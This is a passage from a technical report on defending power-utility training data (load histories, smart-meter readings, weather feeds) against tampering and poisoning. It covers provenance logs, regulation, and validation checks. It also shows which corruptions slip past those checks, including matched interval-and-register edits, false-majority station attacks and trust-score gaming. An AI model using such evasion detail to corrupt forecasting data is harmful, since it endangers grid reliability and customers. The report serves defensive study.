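Here eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means the two pieces are joined. Changing entry 500 changes its hash and all the later ones. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the utility should regularly deposit the latest hash with someone else, such as an outside auditor. Even then, nobody can tell from the log that a reading never arrived unless the device numbers its messages.

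A variant called a Merkle tree hashes the rows in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and repeats this until a single code remains. In a history of 26,280 rows, about 15 hashes are enough to prove that one row belongs to the signed set. An outside reviewer can therefore check a disputed reading without receiving everyone else's.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other American and allied agencies, recommends combining these tools. It says organisations should keep a signed, append-only database of changes, and whoever revises the data should sign the revision. Organisations should verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database. The guidance also allows for deleting old material. Privacy law may require a utility to delete household readings, so the utility can keep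 the hashes in the log and the readings elsewhere.

These tools protect data only from the day a utility adopts them. If someone poisoned a load history in 2022 and the utility signs it today, the signature protects the poisoned version. For earlier years, the best evidence is a record the suspect could not have changed, such as an old backup, a market operator's settlement data or a neighbouring utility's measurements of a shared line.

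### How a historian alters what it stores

Many data historians save space by discarding readings that lie close to a straight line between two others. When a user asks for a missing reading, the software interpolates it. In the example below, a historian that may discard readings within 0.2 MW of the line stores only the loads at 14:00 and 15:00. Someone later raises the stored 15:00 value from 9.6 to 11.6 MW.

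| Time | Measured load, MW | Load returned by the historian | Load returned after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 14:15 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 14:30 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| 14:45 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| 15:00 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 11.6 |

The compression alone does little harm, with errors of at most 0.1 MW. But changing one stored value falsifies four of the five loads, as well as any that the historian interpolates between 15:00 and the next stored value. A poisoning rate calculated from the training table can therefore overstate how many stored values an attacker had to change. The false loads also rise smoothly, so a check for sudden jumps may miss them. The provenance record should include the compression tolerance and mark interpolated values.

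When a communications link fails, the field device or interface software may save its readings and send them later, or an engineer may enter estimates. To accept these backfills, the historian must let some accounts write values with old time stamps, which an attacker could exploit. Using a separate account for backfills and a work order for each one makes unexplained entries easier to find.

Operators also type in values when a sensor fails. The control software usually marks these values as manual with a quality code, but an export script may drop the code, and the model is then trained on the operator's guess as if it were a measurement.

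Clock errors can corrupt a load history even when every value in it is genuine. If a feeder's load rises from 8.4 MW at 16:00 to 9.2 MW at 17:00 and the device's clock is an hour fast, the 17:00 row will contain 8.4 MW, paired with the wrong temperature. Daylight saving time causes a similar error if one system adjusts for it and another does not. Storing all times in Coordinated Universal Time avoids the daylight saving error. The record should also show when someone last checked each clock.

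### Copies outside the control network

Analysts rarely train models directly on the control-room historian. The data usually go first to a replica on a buffer network, then to a business database and perhaps to a cloud service. Each copy has its own administrators, and a correction in one may never reach the others. The utility should therefore regularly compare hashes of data from the same period across all the copies, computing them before any step that rounds or averages the values.

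*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, recommends pushing data out of the control network through one-way transfers and audited staging buffers, so that the AI system has no standing connection through which an intruder could reach the controls. This does not protect the exported data from its own administrators, who can poison a model without touching the control network.

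Historians also have ordinary software flaws. In January 2023 the security company Claroty disclosed five in GE's Proficy Historian, one of which allowed commands to run even after a login had failed. GE released a corrected version. No public report links these flaws to tampering with a utility's stored data, but such flaws matter for training data because they may let an intruder change stored values without using an account the utility monitors.

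### Who can write to the history

CISA advises operators to know where the operational data used for training are stored and who can view or modify them, including suppliers with remote, cloud or offshore access. Operators can start by listing every account that can write to any stage between the sensor and the training table, along with how many series each account can change and how far back. They can then use these limits to keep tests of the damage from poisoning realistic.

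If five people use the same administrator password, the log shows only that one of them made a change, so each person needs their own account. The program that trains the model should have read-only access. An administrator who can edit load data should not also control the log of edits. A second person should approve the reason for any bulk change to old data before the database accepts it.

### What the law requires in North America

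The binding cybersecurity rules for the North American grid are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. They protect the control systems of the bulk electric system, which generally means equipment at 100 kV or higher. Whether they apply to a training history depends on where the utility stores it.

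FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) defines a Cyber Asset as a programmable device, including its software and data. A Cyber Asset becomes a BES Cyber Asset, the kind the CIP standards chiefly protect, if its failure or misuse would harm the bulk electric system within 15 minutes. A data historian that only stores past measurements would usually fall outside that definition, because poisoned data would do harm after the model is next retrained, perhaps weeks later. But if the historian shares a protected network with a BES Cyber Asset, it counts as a Protected Cyber Asset and gets the same impact rating as the highest-rated system on that network.

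The standards normally don't cover a copy of the same data on a business server, or systems used only for local distribution, including most household meters. They therefore give the least protection to the data that would probably be easiest to poison. Even when they cover a historian, the database that stores grid measurements over time, they do little to protect the values in it.

| Standard | What it governs | Effect on a training history |
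|---|---|---|
| CIP-004 | Staff access to covered systems and to sensitive information about them | Limits who can log in to a covered historian |
| CIP-010 | Changes to software and system settings | Covers an update of the historian, but not an edit to an old load |
| CIP-011 | Information that could help an attacker reach covered systems | Mainly protects secrecy, and ordinary past loads probably do not qualify |
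| CIP-012 | Real-time data in transit between control centres | Protects the values until they arrive |
| CIP-013 | Security risks from suppliers of covered systems | May reach the historian's supplier, but usually not a weather-data supplier |

The current version of CIP-012 had an effective date of July 1, 2026, and covers data integrity as well as confidentiality and availability, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that CIP-010 has a gap, because a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the baseline that the standard tracks. Retraining on poisoned historical data has the same effect, because it changes only the model's parameters and not the software.

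A control centre's duties also depend on its impact rating. A centre that operates at least 1,500 MW of generation in one interconnection is rated medium impact or higher. FERC's auditors found that some companies had left small distributed plants out of the total. In some cases, a company operated more than 500 of these plants, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 MVA. A centre rated too low may lack controls it should have, which would leave its historian less protected. The revised CIP-003 in a rule by FERC (2026) gives low-impact sites some protection by requiring them to authenticate remote users and detect malicious communications.

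Two other changes could affect historians. FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards and new definitions that let utilities use virtualization, in which several virtual computers share one physical machine. A utility with a virtual historian should check the historian's status under the new definitions. Standards for cloud systems are still in draft. In *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, Alrich criticises the draft's undefined terms but supports its use of the 15-minute test. If the final standards keep that test, a cloud copy used only for training would probably remain outside the rules.

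### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate their training data. Article 10 requires data-governance practices that cover the origin of the data. Both duties apply to safety components in the supply of electricity. A theft detector is hardly a safety component, and it is less clear whether a load forecaster is one. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes electricity supply.

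### Voluntary guidance and actual practice

The NSA and CISA documents are advisory and impose no legal duties, and CISA states that all actions under its document are voluntary. The US Energy Department's cloud security profile of December 1, 2026 is also entirely voluntary, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expected standards to lag behind adoption.

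The advice also leaves gaps for a grid operator. Much of NSA's section on data suppliers covers collections of web pages and images, where a buyer can compare a download with the publisher's hash. A utility measures each feeder load itself, and only once, so it has no publisher's hash to check against. The historian may also discard some of the readings. Hashing is still useful, and works best as close to the sensor as possible, before compression, although older field devices may be unable to sign anything.

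Evidence of actual practice is indirect. In 2025, FERC's auditors found that most of the security procedures they examined met the binding requirements, but that some companies used cloud services without ensuring compliance or proper oversight, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. Stewart and colleagues note that many smaller utilities adopted cloud technology quickly because they face less regulation, so their training data may be among the least protected. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that in the 2026 audits, FERC's staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks under the CIP standards. Companies generally controlled these tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access.

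Data quality is a further obstacle. EPRI Journal (2026), the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute, reports that most utilities lack the data readiness to benefit fully from AI, and mentions inconsistent quality and limited access across the company. A utility that struggles to find its data will also struggle to trace where they came from. No public survey or audit appears to count how many utilities freeze their training tables, log edits to old values or sign their data.

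### A provenance record for one feeder

Suppose a utility trains a load forecaster on the hourly load of Feeder 12, one of four feeders at a substation. The general part of the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Series | Feeder 12, hourly average load in MW, local standard time all year |
| Source | Relay 12-A, firmware 5.1, scaling factor unchanged since 2021 |
| Clock | Satellite time, last checked on July 1, 2026 |
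| Path | Relay, SCADA, control-room historian, business copy, training table |
| Compression | Tolerance of 0.05 MW, interpolated values marked |
| Write access | SCADA interface, gap-filling script, technician A, two historian administrators, data engineer B |
| Training run 27 | Frozen table of 26,304 hours to July 31, 2026, its signed hash, and the versions of the export and training software |

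The log adds the story of each value. On July 14, the link to the relay was down from 14:00 to 17:00. The entries for the hour from 15:00 to 16:00 are:

| Stored | Load | Written by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 15, 02:00 | 8.6 MW | Gap-filling script, version 2.4 | No reading received |
| July 16, 10:20 | 9.2 MW | Technician A | Raw reading recovered from the relay's memory, work order attached |
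| July 20, 18:45 | 8.3 MW | Data engineer B | "Outlier" |
| August 1, 03:00 | 8.3 MW | Export script, version 3.1 | Frozen copy for training run 27 |

A reviewer in August finds that every hash matches, every signature is valid, the log is intact, and the model was trained on exactly the table described in the record. But engineer B replaced a raw reading with a load almost 10% lower, gave a one-word reason and had no second approver.

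The reviewer then checks the two values against a separate meter on the substation's transformer, which recorded 30.9 MW for that hour. The other three feeders together carried 21.5 MW, so the total for all four is 30.7 MW with the raw reading and 29.8 MW with the edited one. The raw reading is probably right, because its total is closer to the transformer's figure.

The reviewer searches the log and finds 40 more edits by the same engineer, all downward and all on afternoons above 30 °C. These hot hours have high leverage, so an attacker who wanted low summer forecasts would choose them. But an honest engineer with a crude outlier rule might have produced the same pattern, because the highest loads also occur on hot afternoons. The reviewer cannot tell from the log which explanation is right, but can still run a damage test on a copy of the frozen table with the 41 raw readings restored.

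## Checking and filling in meter readings before they enter the history

One million hourly meters produce 24 million readings a day, too many for staff to review by hand. Software therefore does most of the validation, estimation and editing (VEE) before bills go out, and marks the readings it replaces. A model trained on billing data learns from the readings left after VEE, so the software's rules affect which false readings enter the training data.

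### The checks and their thresholds

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) set out detailed thresholds in its *Standards for Validating, Editing, and Estimating Monthly and Interval Data*. The document accompanies the *Direct Access Standards for Metering and Meter Data (DASMMD) in California* (1999), which applies to the market where customers can buy electricity from competing suppliers. Utilities may use different settings today, but the document shows how each check works.

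A meter records consumption over fixed intervals, usually 15 minutes or an hour. It also has a register, which keeps a running total like a car's odometer.

| Check | What fails | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | A meter clock more than 3 minutes off | Past readings with shifted times, if their number is right |
| Interval count | More or fewer intervals than expected | False values in the right number of intervals |
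| Register comparison | Intervals whose sum differs from the register's advance by more than two meter multipliers | Consumption moved from one hour to another |
| Spike | A daily peak more than 2.8 times the third-highest reading | Any reading that is too low |
| Reactive energy | An interval with reactive energy but no active energy | A reading that is too low but not zero |
| High or low use | A month whose daily average is more than 50% above or below that of the same month last year | A 49% reduction |
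| Zero use | An active account with no consumption all month | A meter that records nothing on all but one day |

The meter multiplier corrects for the transformers that scale down the current and voltage of large customers. A household meter has a multiplier of 1, so its intervals may differ from the register by up to 2 kWh. With a multiplier of 80, the tolerance is 160 kWh. Reactive energy flows back and forth between the grid and devices such as motors. A meter that records reactive energy but no active energy, the kind customers normally pay for, may be faulty.

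Staff can overrule a failed check. They may read the meter again, look for similar patterns on similar days or ask the customer. If they decide the data reflect actual use, the data become "verified" and count as valid. CPUC allows this even after the register comparison fails, as long as the readings look reasonable on inspection. False values that resemble normal consumption can therefore count as valid even after failing a check.

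If a customer's data fail a check for three months in a row and staff confirm that they are genuine, the company can loosen that customer's spike and high/low thresholds. This prevents repeated false alarms at, for example, a factory with irregular shifts, but it also weakens the checks against a later attack on that factory's data.

The high/low check also depends on earlier data, so a household's use can fall from 28 kWh a day last year to 14 this year and 7 the next without failing the check. The *NHH Meter Reading Validation Algorithm* (2013) describes a related problem with Britain's older meters. The company reading the meter calculated an expected value from the customer's estimated annual consumption, but had no permitted way to change that estimate if it was unsuitable or even negative.

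### A day of 24 readings

Suppose a household's register advances from 41,250 to 41,278 kWh on Wednesday, June 10, 2026. The meter's clock is correct, and the utility receives these hourly readings:

| Hours starting at | Readings in kWh |
|---|---|
| 00:00 to 05:00 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 |
| 06:00 to 11:00 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, missing, missing, 0.9 |
| 12:00 to 17:00 | 1.0, 9.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, missing |
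| 18:00 to 23:00 | missing, missing, 1.9, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8 |

The interval count is 19 instead of 24. The register comparison passes because the readings add up to 27.1 kWh and the register advanced by 28 kWh, but these totals are close only because the false 9.1 kWh reading at 13:00 happens to make up for most of the missing consumption. The spike check catches the false reading because it exceeds the limit of 5.3 kWh, which is based on the third-highest reading of 1.9 kWh. This is a good reason for CPUC to require companies to run every check.

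The utility must now estimate six hours. For gaps of up to two hours, the rules require a straight line between the neighbouring valid readings, which gives 0.97 and 0.93 kWh for the two morning hours and 1.1 kWh for 13:00. The evening gap lasts three hours, so the utility averages the same hours on the three nearest Wednesdays with valid data. These are June 3, June 17 and May 27. June 24 is as close as May 27, but the rules require the earlier date in a tie. Suppose the three evenings average 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 kWh.

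The utility can then scale its estimates to match the register. The 18 valid readings add up to 18 kWh, which leaves 10 kWh for the other six hours. The estimates total only 9 kWh, so the utility multiplies each by 10/9.

| Hour | Actual use, kWh | First estimate, kWh | After scaling, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| 10:00 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 13:00 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
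| 17:00 | 2.4 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| 18:00 | 2.6 | 2.20 | 2.44 |
| 19:00 | 2.3 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

The daily total is now correct, so a customer with a single price per kilowatt-hour gets an accurate bill. But the three evening hours are still 9% too low, and a model trained on them would learn a lower evening peak. The error would matter most if June 10 was hotter than the other Wednesdays, because the history would then pair hot weather with the consumption of milder days. CPUC notes in its rules for monthly readings that a household's past use may be a poor guide where the weather varies widely, and it offers a method based on similar customers nearby.

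The rules specify when to estimate a reading but don't show how often utilities have to do so, so a utility should count the estimated and rejected readings in its own history by month, hour and temperature. Even when the annual rate is low, there can be many estimates on the few hot days that strongly influence a load-forecasting model.

### Lowered in the database or inside the meter

The register comparison works well against someone who changes only the interval readings in the database. Suppose the household uses 28 kWh every day for 30 days, and an attacker tries four kinds of corruption:

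| Corruption | Sum of intervals | Register's advance | Register comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 840 kWh | 840 kWh | Passes |
| Intervals lowered by 10% in the database | 756 kWh | 840 kWh | Fails |
| Evening consumption moved to the night in the database | 840 kWh | 840 kWh | Passes |
| Meter altered to record 10% too little | 756 kWh | 756 kWh | Passes |
| Intervals and register readings both lowered in the database | 756 kWh | 756 kWh | Passes |

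The comparison is more sensitive over long periods because the 2 kWh tolerance does not grow with consumption. A 7% cut removes 1.96 kWh from one day, just within the limit. Over 30 days, the same cut removes 58.8 kWh, far above it. An analyst who has daily register readings should therefore also compare the totals for whole months and years.

Utilities normally compare the intervals with the register before they publish the data. If someone lowers the stored intervals afterwards, nobody will notice the mismatch with the register unless the utility repeats the comparison.

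An attacker would find it harder to keep lowering the stored register readings as well, because a register is cumulative and the gap grows with each cut. After a year of 10% cuts, the database would be 1,022 kWh behind the meter's display. A technician could find the difference by reading the display, and so could a customer whose bill shows the register reading. Electricity Forum's *150,000 time-of-use bills incorrect* reports that around 2010 the federal agency Measurement Canada was concerned that Ontario's time-of-use bills did not show this reading.

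The comparison can also become circular. Some software fills in missing daily register readings from average use, and these estimates often disagree with the intervals. A patent, *Systems, methods and software for adjusting read data from utility meters* (2013), proposes calculating them from the intervals instead. This leaves staff fewer errors to resolve, but a register reading calculated from false intervals will agree with them. For this check, the utility should use only register readings that came from the meter.

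Routine corrections can have the same effect. If a meter has run slow or fast, CPUC's rules allow the utility to multiply both the intervals and the register readings by one correction factor. A wrong factor of 0.9 could lower a year of data at once, and the intervals would still match the register readings. A second person should therefore check each factor against the meter's test report.

A dishonest customer can tamper with the measurement itself. *Advanced Metering Infrastructures* (Bendiab, Grammatikakis and colleagues, 2020) lists magnets and changes to the meter's transformation ratio among the known methods. If the tampering lowers the measurement before the meter calculates its interval readings and running total, both fall together. A 10% reduction also stays well within the 50% limit of the high/low check.

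A second meter would give independent evidence. Some wholesale connections in Ontario have a main and an alternate meter, and the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO) automatically checks both for missing data under its *Settlements and Billing* (2020). Most households have only one meter, so the utility has to look for evidence elsewhere on the network.

### Billing data as training data

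VEE mainly serves billing and settlement, the calculation of what market participants owe each other. IESO's *Revenue Metering* (2012) places it directly before the settlement of wholesale accounts. For households, Ontario's Smart Metering Entity runs VEE centrally and returns the results to local distributors for billing, according to *Collection, management and improved utilization of smart metering data*. The entity also uses the validated data for reports to the energy regulator and others.

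Billing and training tolerate different errors. A 3% error in one household's readings changes one bill slightly, but the same error in every household's readings shifts the whole load forecast by about 3%. CPUC also does not require validation of data that companies provide only for information. A model trained on such data could learn from unchecked readings, even if the utility bills its customers correctly.

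Estimation can spread a false reading to other days. If someone lowers the readings for the evening of June 3 by 30% and they pass the checks, an estimate based on three Wednesdays, including that one, will be about 10% too low before scaling. The same false readings can be used to fill several gaps. Scaling to an accurate register limits the error, but a register inside a tampered meter would match the false readings. CPUC forbids using estimated intervals to calculate further estimates, which stops the error from spreading from one estimate to the next. Verified readings can still be used, so a false reading that staff verify by mistake can affect later estimates.

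Meter readings are often corrected later. AEMO's *Metrology Procedure* (2022), a draft of Australia's rules, requires companies to replace substituted readings when actual ones become available, and to notify affected market participants within two business days of substituting a reading. These steps keep the market's records up to date, but they don't update a training table that an analyst copied earlier. If the utility recovers the missing evening readings for June 10 two weeks later, the bill may use the true 7.3 kWh while the model is still trained on 6.7 kWh.

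Elexon's *BSCP701*, Britain's procedure for smart-meter data, still has a process for amending consumption in the version that took effect on November 5, 2026. Australia's procedure, AEMO's *Metrology Procedures and Unmetered Loads*, changes often, with version 8.11 listed for June 2026, so an old history may contain readings that passed checks under different rules.

Status flags help only if they reach the training table. The Australian draft marks actual readings A, temporary substitutes S, forward estimates E and final substitutes F. California's rules also require a record of which checks each interval failed and how the company estimated its value. An analyst can easily lose this information when converting 15-minute readings to hourly values. If one of the four readings is an estimate, the conversion script can still add up the consumption, but it needs a separate rule for combining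 the flags. No public survey appears to measure how often utilities drop the flags.

Even a complete set of flags does not reveal every edit. Under the Australian draft, a company may replace one actual reading with another, and both carry the flag A. The utility can find such changes only if it keeps the earlier values, as described in the section on provenance.

### Checks to add before training

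The most useful additional check compares customer meters with the meter on the feeder that supplies them:

unexplained energy = feeder reading − sum of customer readings − estimated losses

Suppose a small feeder serves 100 homes that each use 28 kWh a day, and its lines and transformers lose 70 kWh. The feeder meter records 2,870 kWh. If one customer's meter records 10% too little, the unexplained energy is 2.8 kWh, about 0.1% of the total, which ordinary measurement errors would hide. If a bad firmware update does the same to all 100 meters, the unexplained energy is 280 kWh, or almost 10%. Comparing the feeder reading with the customer readings plus losses therefore protects a load forecaster better than it protects the individual records used to train a theft detector.

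Utilities should make this comparison for every hour. If someone shifts 0.5 kWh of each home's recorded consumption from 18:00 to 03:00, the daily totals still agree, but the hourly comparison shows 50 kWh of unexplained energy at 18:00 and 50 kWh of excess metered consumption at 03:00. It would also reveal clock errors that affect many meters.

The utility should estimate losses from the resistance and load of the lines. If it treats the average past gap as normal losses, it can accept a long-running theft or false reading as part of the baseline. Unmetered street lights and errors in the list of connected homes also cause gaps, so the utility should investigate an unexplained difference before attributing it to tampering.

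The customer readings in the sum must also be independent of the feeder reading. The Australian draft lets companies calculate one unknown flow at a network node from the others. A reading filled in this way balances automatically, so the match is not evidence that the readings are correct. The draft also lets companies use control-room (SCADA) data as check data, so a false control-room measurement could enter the meter history as a substitute. The analyst should leave both kinds of substitute out of the comparison.

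The utility can compare each home's change in consumption with that of similar customers nearby. CPUC's optional method for monthly readings calculates the normal change for each area and consumption level from the previous day's meter readings. In its example, a customer who used 400 kWh last month passes if they use 354 to 446 kWh this month. The method based on the customer's own history would accept 160 to 800 kWh if the reference month was also 400 kWh and both months had the same length. The narrower range would also flag more genuine changes, and the comparison with neighbours would miss an attack that lowered the whole neighbourhood's readings together.

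Finally, the analyst can train the model with and without the estimated and manually verified readings and compare both versions on trusted data. If the results differ noticeably, the utility should recover the original readings where possible and give the remaining estimates less weight. Removing every estimate could leave the model with few examples of the conditions operators most need to forecast, since communication failures during storms or heatwaves may mean that many readings from those periods are estimates.

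## Checking weather data and other data bought or taken from outside

A utility can compare its customers' meters with its own feeder meters, but it seldom owns the thermometers that its load forecaster depends on. It takes temperature histories from a weather service or buys them from a vendor, and it may also get load datasets and pretrained models from outside. Small temperature errors matter because one extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot summer day can raise a city's demand by hundreds of megawatts (Crosier, *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, 2026).

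### Weather data in grid models

| Data | What they contain | Typical use | How false values can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station observations | Readings from fixed instruments, often at airports | Training load forecasters | Tampering, a faulty sensor or a change in transit |
| Archived forecasts | Past forecasts, stored as issued | Training and testing with realistic forecast errors | False observations at the start of the forecast, or an edited archive |
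| Reanalysis | Past weather on a regular grid, reconstructed from observations and a weather model | Long training histories | False observations, or an altered download |
| Satellite products | Cloud and sunlight estimates from images | Solar forecasting | Processing errors or altered files |
| Private stations | Readings from sensors that households and companies own | Local detail | The owner moves, heats or imitates a sensor |

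Utilities usually train load-forecasting models on observed temperatures but run them on forecast temperatures. False observations can therefore poison a model, but false forecasts can do so only if the utility also saves them for training.

### Weather data at ISO New England

A single load forecast can depend on data from several suppliers. *Weather Applications in ISO New England's Long-Term Load Forecast* (Rojo, 2024) lists four sources of weather data: ERA5, a public reanalysis; a version of ERA5 that a consultant adjusts for climate change; vendor-delivered observations from automated airport stations; and station forecasts from several vendors. The day-ahead load forecast uses 23 stations. For the long-term forecast, ISO New England takes ERA5 values from the grid points nearest those stations and uses them both to train the models and to validate them. Corrupted values would therefore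 distort the model and its test in the same way, and the test might not reveal the corruption.

ISO New England combines its vendors' weather forecasts by a written procedure, *Create Demand Forecast* (2023). Each morning a forecaster retrieves them and checks whether they agree. If they differ, the forecaster compares them with other sources, such as the National Weather Service. The forecaster uses a daily report on each vendor's accuracy over the past seven days to choose the best available weather input. A colleague reviews the resulting load forecast. An older, undated ISO New England article, *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use*, put the number of private vendors at three.

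This procedure should catch a vendor whose feed alone is wrong, but it gives less protection against a weather station that reports false readings. The vendors' data are based on National Weather Service stations, according to ISO New England's *ISO-NE weather forecast improvements aid grid operations* (2023), so three vendors may agree only because they rely on the same station. The accuracy report could also mislead the forecaster, because if it scores the vendors against the false readings, the vendor that predicted the true temperature will look least accurate.

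Past forecast errors can also become training data. ISO New England (2026) has presented a prototype that uses them, along with a public set of alternative weather forecasts, to estimate the uncertainty of its load forecast. A false observation would appear in the training data as a forecast error and make the weather look harder to predict than it was.

### From one thermometer to a training table

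Suppose someone heats an airport sensor so that it reads 5 °C too high for an hour. The weather service publishes the reading, several vendors copy it, and a utility's nightly import job stores it beside the load for that hour. At the next retraining, the model learns from the false temperature paired with that load. Some models react sooner, such as the "fast" neural networks described in ISO New England's procedure, which rely most heavily on the demand and weather of the past two days.

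The damage depends partly on how many stations the utility averages. With equal weights, a 5 °C error at one station shifts the regional average by 0.63 °C if there are eight stations, but by only 0.22 °C if there are 23. *Expanded Weather Analytics for 21-Day to Intra-Day Load Forecasting* (Knowland, 2023) reports that ISO New England went from eight cities to 23 in July 2023. It did so to improve accuracy, but the extra stations also limit the effect of a single false one. Zonal models benefit less, since the same error in a zone with two stations still shifts that zone's average by 2.5 °C.

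A single airport weather station can serve a network company, several electricity retailers and the grid operator. If they all train their models on its readings, falsified past readings push all their forecasts in the same direction. These shared errors do not cancel when the operator adds up the forecasts, as independent errors partly would. If the weather service later corrects its archive, the copies that users have already made remain wrong.

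### A demonstration through weather feeds

In their early demonstration, Chen, Tan and Baosen Zhang attacked running models rather than their training. They trained three neural networks on Swiss load and weather data from 2015 to 2017, then falsified only the temperatures fed to the finished models.

Temperature changes of up to 4 °F raised the models' MAPE from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%. A change of 1 °F moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 MW, on a system whose load normally lies between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. When the attacker pushed the forecasts down in a ten-week simulation with seven generators, the operator had to disconnect customers on 27% or 31% of days, depending on how the attacker chose the false temperatures. One of the two methods required access to the real forecaster's data, which the attacker used to build a substitute forecaster. A follow-up, *Vulnerabilities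 of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), simulated the effects on two standard test grids, again by attacking a running model.

None of these figures measures poisoning. If a utility archived the false temperatures and trained on them, it would get a different model, and values chosen to cause errors in the old model might do little harm to the new one. Liang, He and Chen came closer to that case by altering stored temperatures before training.

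### Tampering with real stations

People have tampered with official weather instruments for money. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, describes a conspiracy to interfere with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to collect drought insurance payments. Both farmers pleaded guilty. The methods included covering gauges with farm equipment, filling them with silicone and cutting their wires. The National Weather Service operated some of the gauges, so false dry days entered official records. A hydropower forecasting model trained on data from those gauges would have learned from the false readings.

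Betting was already a motive for tampering with weather data in the 1920s, when gamblers offered US weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Someone may have tampered with a weather station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026. At the time, its readings decided bets on the city's daily high on the prediction market Polymarket. The readings jumped on the evenings of April 6 and 15. On April 15, they peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, began to fall, then climbed from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The analytics firm Bubblemaps found no such spike at other stations in the area, and one bettor made $21,398 from a $119 stake, NPR reported in *French police probe suspected weather device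 tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

The national weather service, Météo-France, filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. It cited physical findings on an instrument as well as the sensor data, according to DL News. The investigation was still open in late August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026). Nobody has publicly established what made the readings rise or who was responsible, and online jokes about a hair dryer are speculation. No public report connects the episode with an electricity forecast. But whatever the motive, a load model that uses each day's highest temperature would have been given 21.9 °C instead of 18.8 °C for April 15.

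The incentive is growing. Kalshi, another prediction market, told Bloomberg that its weather and climate trading was on track to reach $1.1 billion a year. Utilities may also start using market prices as weather data. Crosier converted five years of Kalshi prices into temperature forecasts for seven American cities and found that their root mean square error was about 10% lower than that of the best single public forecast. A utility that adopted such a forecast would be relying on traders whose profits depend on readings from particular stations.

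### Range, rate and neighbour checks

A range check rejects values that are implausible for the place and season. It would have accepted the Paris reading, since 21.9 °C is an ordinary temperature for an April day. A rate check limits how fast a value may change. A limit of 3 °C in 15 minutes would have flagged the Paris jump, but this check needs readings every few minutes. A utility that stores only hourly values can't use such a tight limit, because genuine temperatures often change by 3 °C in an hour.

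Other instruments at the same station can help distinguish local heating of a sensor from a change in the weather. Heating the air around a sensor lowers the relative humidity without removing moisture, so the dew point stays about the same. Warm air brought by the wind usually has a different dew point. Humidity fell abruptly in Paris, which fits local heating but does not prove it.

The next step is to compare the station with its neighbours. Suppose five stations, A to E, have true temperatures between 34.6 and 35.4 °C, after adjustment for altitude. The utility compares each reading with the median of the other four and rejects it if the two differ by more than 3 °C. In the first attack, someone lowers the reading at E by 5 °C, and in the second, the readings at C, D and E by 5 °C each.

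| Station | True, °C | One false: reading | Difference from the others' median | Three false: reading | Difference from the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34.6 | 34.6 | −0.4 | 34.6 | **+4.4** |
| B | 35.1 | 35.1 | +0.4 | 35.1 | **+4.9** |
| C | 34.9 | 34.9 | +0.1 | 29.9 | −2.6 |
| D | 35.4 | 35.4 | +0.7 | 30.4 | −1.9 |
| E | 35.0 | 30.0 | **−5.0** | 30.0 | −2.5 |

With one false station, the check rejects E, and the average of the other four is 35.0 °C, which is correct. With three false stations, it rejects the two genuine ones and keeps the false ones, so the utility stores 30.1 °C for a 35 °C afternoon. Without the check it would have stored 32.0 °C, so the check increases the error.

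The utility can use a weather model to detect the false majority. If the model's estimate for the area is 34.2 °C and the utility applies the same 3 °C limit, stations A and B pass and the other three fail. But the estimate must be independent of those three stations. Weather models start from observations, so the analyst should check whether this one used their readings.

The utility can also give more weight to stations with high trust scores. A simple rule keeps 90% of a station's score each day and adds 0.1 if the station passed its checks, so a score of 1 falls to 0.59 after five failed days. If A and B have a weight of 1 and the three false stations have 0.3, a check against the weighted median accepts A and B and rejects the others. But the scores help only if they predate the attack. If the utility starts scoring when the false majority is already in place, A and B will lose trust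 and the false stations will gain it. A patient attacker can also report honestly until a station's score is high, then send false data.

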